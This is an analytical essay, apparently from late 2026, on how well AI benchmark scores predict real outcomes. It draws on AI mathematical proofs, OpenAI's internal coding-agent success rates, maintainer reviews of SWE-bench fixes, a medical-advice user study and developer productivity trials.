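On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of them concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that they are all on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing region at the edge of the strip. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the 199-page paper, in which OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The standard estimate of the number of primes below x is therefore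 off by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^80, there are about 5 × 10^77 primes below x, and the error is at most around 10^70.

The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The checked statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to differ subtly from the intended one. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

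Another paper in the release proves the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is as hard to find a solution even slightly better than a standard method gives as it is to solve the hardest puzzles whose answers are easy to check. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports the reaction of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She found that the proof depends on a strange new recursive code instead of either of the codes researchers in the field had been using.

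Contamination in the ordinary sense can't explain these proofs, though it can explain some weaker claims of the same kind. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions in the existing literature. That can happen with an obscure problem that a website still lists as open, but it is very unlikely with one that hundreds of specialists are working on. A model also couldn't have got all the October results by repeating what experts believed. One of them settles a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, and Aaronson writes that the answer is the opposite of what most experts expected.

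The models did draw on published methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used a trick of his from a recent paper, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. Chollet would count that paper as part of the model's experience, so the proofs don't establish how efficiently the model learns. But a mathematician who used Sauer's trick to solve two unrelated open problems would get credit for both, and applying it this way is, by any ordinary standard, generalisation well beyond practised questions.

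### Selected successes

OpenAI published the problems its model solved, but a reader also needs the failures to make a forecast. Leech and colleagues report that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems, so the 372 it published are roughly 9% of the total. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems posed. In another 27%, the model settled special cases. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The company had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which problems are included or how long the model works on each.

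Nobody proves the Unique Games Conjecture by luck, so a single success is enough to establish that a system can do such work. The success rate matters for predicting whether it will solve the next problem. Henry Wilton, another mathematician who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, objected that OpenAI had not shared how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed. He considers this information essential for any serious scientific discussion of the tools.

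djbinder's list is less open to this objection because the ranking depends on how often papers mention a problem and not on who solved it. It also avoids a trap that the mathematician Daniel Litt describes in an interview with Epoch AI. People often judge how hard a problem was after seeing the proof, and then it is tempting to decide that whatever a model has just solved was easy. The list does leave out how many of the other 68 problems AI companies tried and failed to solve.

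Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well because they can check their work. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof in each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%, and a proof checker will identify it. A doctor who gets 300 diagnoses from such a system has no equivalent checker. But repeated attempts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which is too little for a vast number of attempts. The zeta function result came from a different procedure and probably took far more. Only 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates.

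The results cover many areas of mathematics. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists work on scheduling, graph colouring, logic, quantum computing and probability, among other subjects. But they leave out some of what mathematicians do. Nicholas Williams points out in the same collection of reactions that his colleagues also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could read it only with help from an AI model, which suggests that skill at proving can exist without skill at explaining.

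A more basic difficulty in validating a benchmark is that an unreleased OpenAI model produced the October results and Alpöge used internal Claude models. Checking whether a score predicts mathematical discovery would require both scores and discoveries for the same set of models, including models that discovered nothing. The proofs are therefore excellent evidence that some AI systems have a deep ability, but we can't tell from them which benchmark measured it.

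### Uneven success at research work

A researcher at an AI company does many tasks besides solving well-defined problems, and models are much better at some of these tasks than at others. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call models "jagged" when they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Humanity's First Exam shows this with pictures of coffee mugs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured this unevenness in the company's own research.

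OpenAI estimated how often coding agents completed the tasks that its researchers gave them without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, in one company's research, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The two kinds of task may also differ in length, but no one could predict both success rates from a single score for the agents' intelligence.

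The percentages depend on how OpenAI judged success. For its September report, also called *Research acceleration*, the company used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to judge, leaving those tasks out would make the agents look better than they are. The November comparison used an updated method. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

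OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. This could have raised the success rate, because researchers send agents more suitable tasks as they learn what agents are good at, or lowered it, because they assign harder tasks as they come to trust them. The doubling between March and October is therefore a better measure of how useful the agents were to their users than of how much more capable they became.

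### Turning scores into hours

Time offers a way to compare figures like these with a test. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, write that the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear and propose a unit that people can interpret. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on a range of software and research tasks, then found the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call its 50% time horizon. The calculation has the same form as item response theory, with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty:

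P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025.

One can apply the same formula to OpenAI's figures by treating every task in each band as if its length were the band's midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 or 5.7 hours. This gives a horizon of about 50 minutes for March 2026 and about two and a quarter hours for October. The calculation is crude, and the March figure is well below the length of the shortest task in the data. Still, by this estimate, OpenAI's agents of March 2026 had about the same horizon on OpenAI's own work as a public model from a year earlier had on METR's tasks.

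Models probably made progress in that year, so the difference more likely comes from the tasks and from how time is measured. Test tasks come with complete instructions and a clear way to score the result, while work inside a company often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down. METR also times outsiders on unfamiliar work, and they are slower than people who know the company's code, so a task that METR measures at one hour would take an employee less time. A time horizon is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it can be applied to a workplace only if someone there has checked it.

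### Code that passes its tests and fails review

When a model with a high benchmark score performs poorly at work, the test may have left out part of what the work requires. The model may also have the ability, but the user or the setting may keep it from being applied. Or the poor result may come from an old model. The first problem calls for a better test, the second for better working methods, and the third for a new trial, but we can't tell from a low success rate which explanation applies.

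Coding gives the most direct comparison. SWE-bench Verified runs two sets of tests on a model's fix for a reported bug. One set failed before the fix and should now pass, and the other passed before and should still pass. Maintainers of real projects check much more than this before they accept a change.

Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in the benchmark, reviewed 296 fixes by Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5 and by GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each fix.

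The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of those human fixes, so their judgement is an imperfect measure. Dividing a model's acceptance rate by 0.68 adjusts for this, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 points below the benchmark scores on average, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't cover.

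Part of the gap arises because each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the reviewer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The result is therefore good evidence that a SWE-bench score overstates how much finished work a model delivers without help, but weaker evidence that the models lacked the ability to finish the work.

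Overly strict tests instead lower scores by rejecting valid fixes. OpenAI says these tests were written to check one specific change. Epoch AI put the share of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified at 5 to 10%, while OpenAI's later audit found faults in at least 16%. When the maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests, they found a valid fix for only one of 27 bug reports. That sample is too small to choose between the estimates, but it suggests that wrongly rejected fixes don't come close to offsetting the wrongly accepted ones.

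All five models are now old, but an account from late 2026 suggests that the problem persists. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, where the number of proposed changes waiting for review rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) writes that much AI-generated code is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, solves one that nobody has, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. A benchmark that gives the model a bug report can't detect such mistakes, because someone else has already chosen the problem.

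Lamb reports observations rather than measurements. He thinks most of the new proposals came from short prompts with little human checking. One user account submitted 12 proposals in under three hours. A careful developer using the same model might well have submitted one good proposal, or none.

### What people get out of a model

*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an experiment that tested the same models with and without a human user. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked what condition the person in each one might have and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever source they normally would.

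When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the people without an assigned model. Neither standard medical exam questions nor conversations in which another AI model played the patient predicted this failure.

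The conversations show two causes of the 60-point loss. Participants often left out symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations. These omissions account for some 20 to 30 points. The larger part of the loss occurred because many participants failed to pick out the relevant condition from the models' other suggestions.

The models were also partly at fault. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got advice to seek emergency care. A good doctor also asks about symptoms a patient forgets to mention. The users' omissions lie outside the construct if the score is supposed to measure medical knowledge, but if it is supposed to measure the ability to advise patients, the construct includes drawing out the facts, which the exam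 did not test.

Software developers have also benefited less from models than the scores seemed to suggest. In a METR trial between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, although the best models of the period could solve around 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. The developers had expected AI to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had.

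The benchmark score and the trial result can both be right. A developer who has worked on a project for years already knows where a bug is likely to be, so the model's skill at finding bugs saves little time, and checking its work takes time that the benchmark doesn't count. The trial measured the effect on experts working in familiar code, which is close to the least favourable case for an AI assistant.

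### Results that models outgrow

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment's results as unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence makes the tools look less useful than they are. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and the researchers could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

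The refusals are weak evidence that the tools had become useful, because the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. But the slowdown of early 2025 is no longer a guide to current tools, and no equally good trial has replaced the first one.

The early results of the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, are also out of date. The index tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans, games and data displays. The freelancers took nearly 29 hours per project on average. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (six of 240), and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% (four).

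GPT-5 also answered more than 98% of Ku's law school admission questions correctly. A person with that score might not be able to animate a product video either, so the two results don't contradict each other. They do show that a near-perfect score on a reasoning exam doesn't predict success at paid work in general. Agents on the index often delivered damaged files, left parts out or produced amateurish work. Such failures are more likely on long projects, since one bad file can ruin a week of otherwise good work. The exam didn't test most of what these clients were paying for, and few benchmarks include sound, video and drawings together.

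Current models might do differently on those 240 projects, since success at OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months of 2026. Litt's interview shows how quickly a sound judgement can become outdated. He spoke after leading models had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and he placed the hardest problems that AI could solve at about that level. He thought the models were weak in number theory and saw no success yet on problems that demand creativity, but he said he wouldn't be surprised if they began to do high-quality research once they could manage tasks that take a person months. Later advances in number theory included the quasi-Riemann result and then the resolution of the Riemann hypothesis itself.

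Comparing a new model's score with an older model's outcome will therefore tend to show a gap, even if the test is good. The remedy is to run the newest models on the old tasks, which is cheap for stored freelance projects but expensive for a trial with 1,298 people. Capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in a November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.
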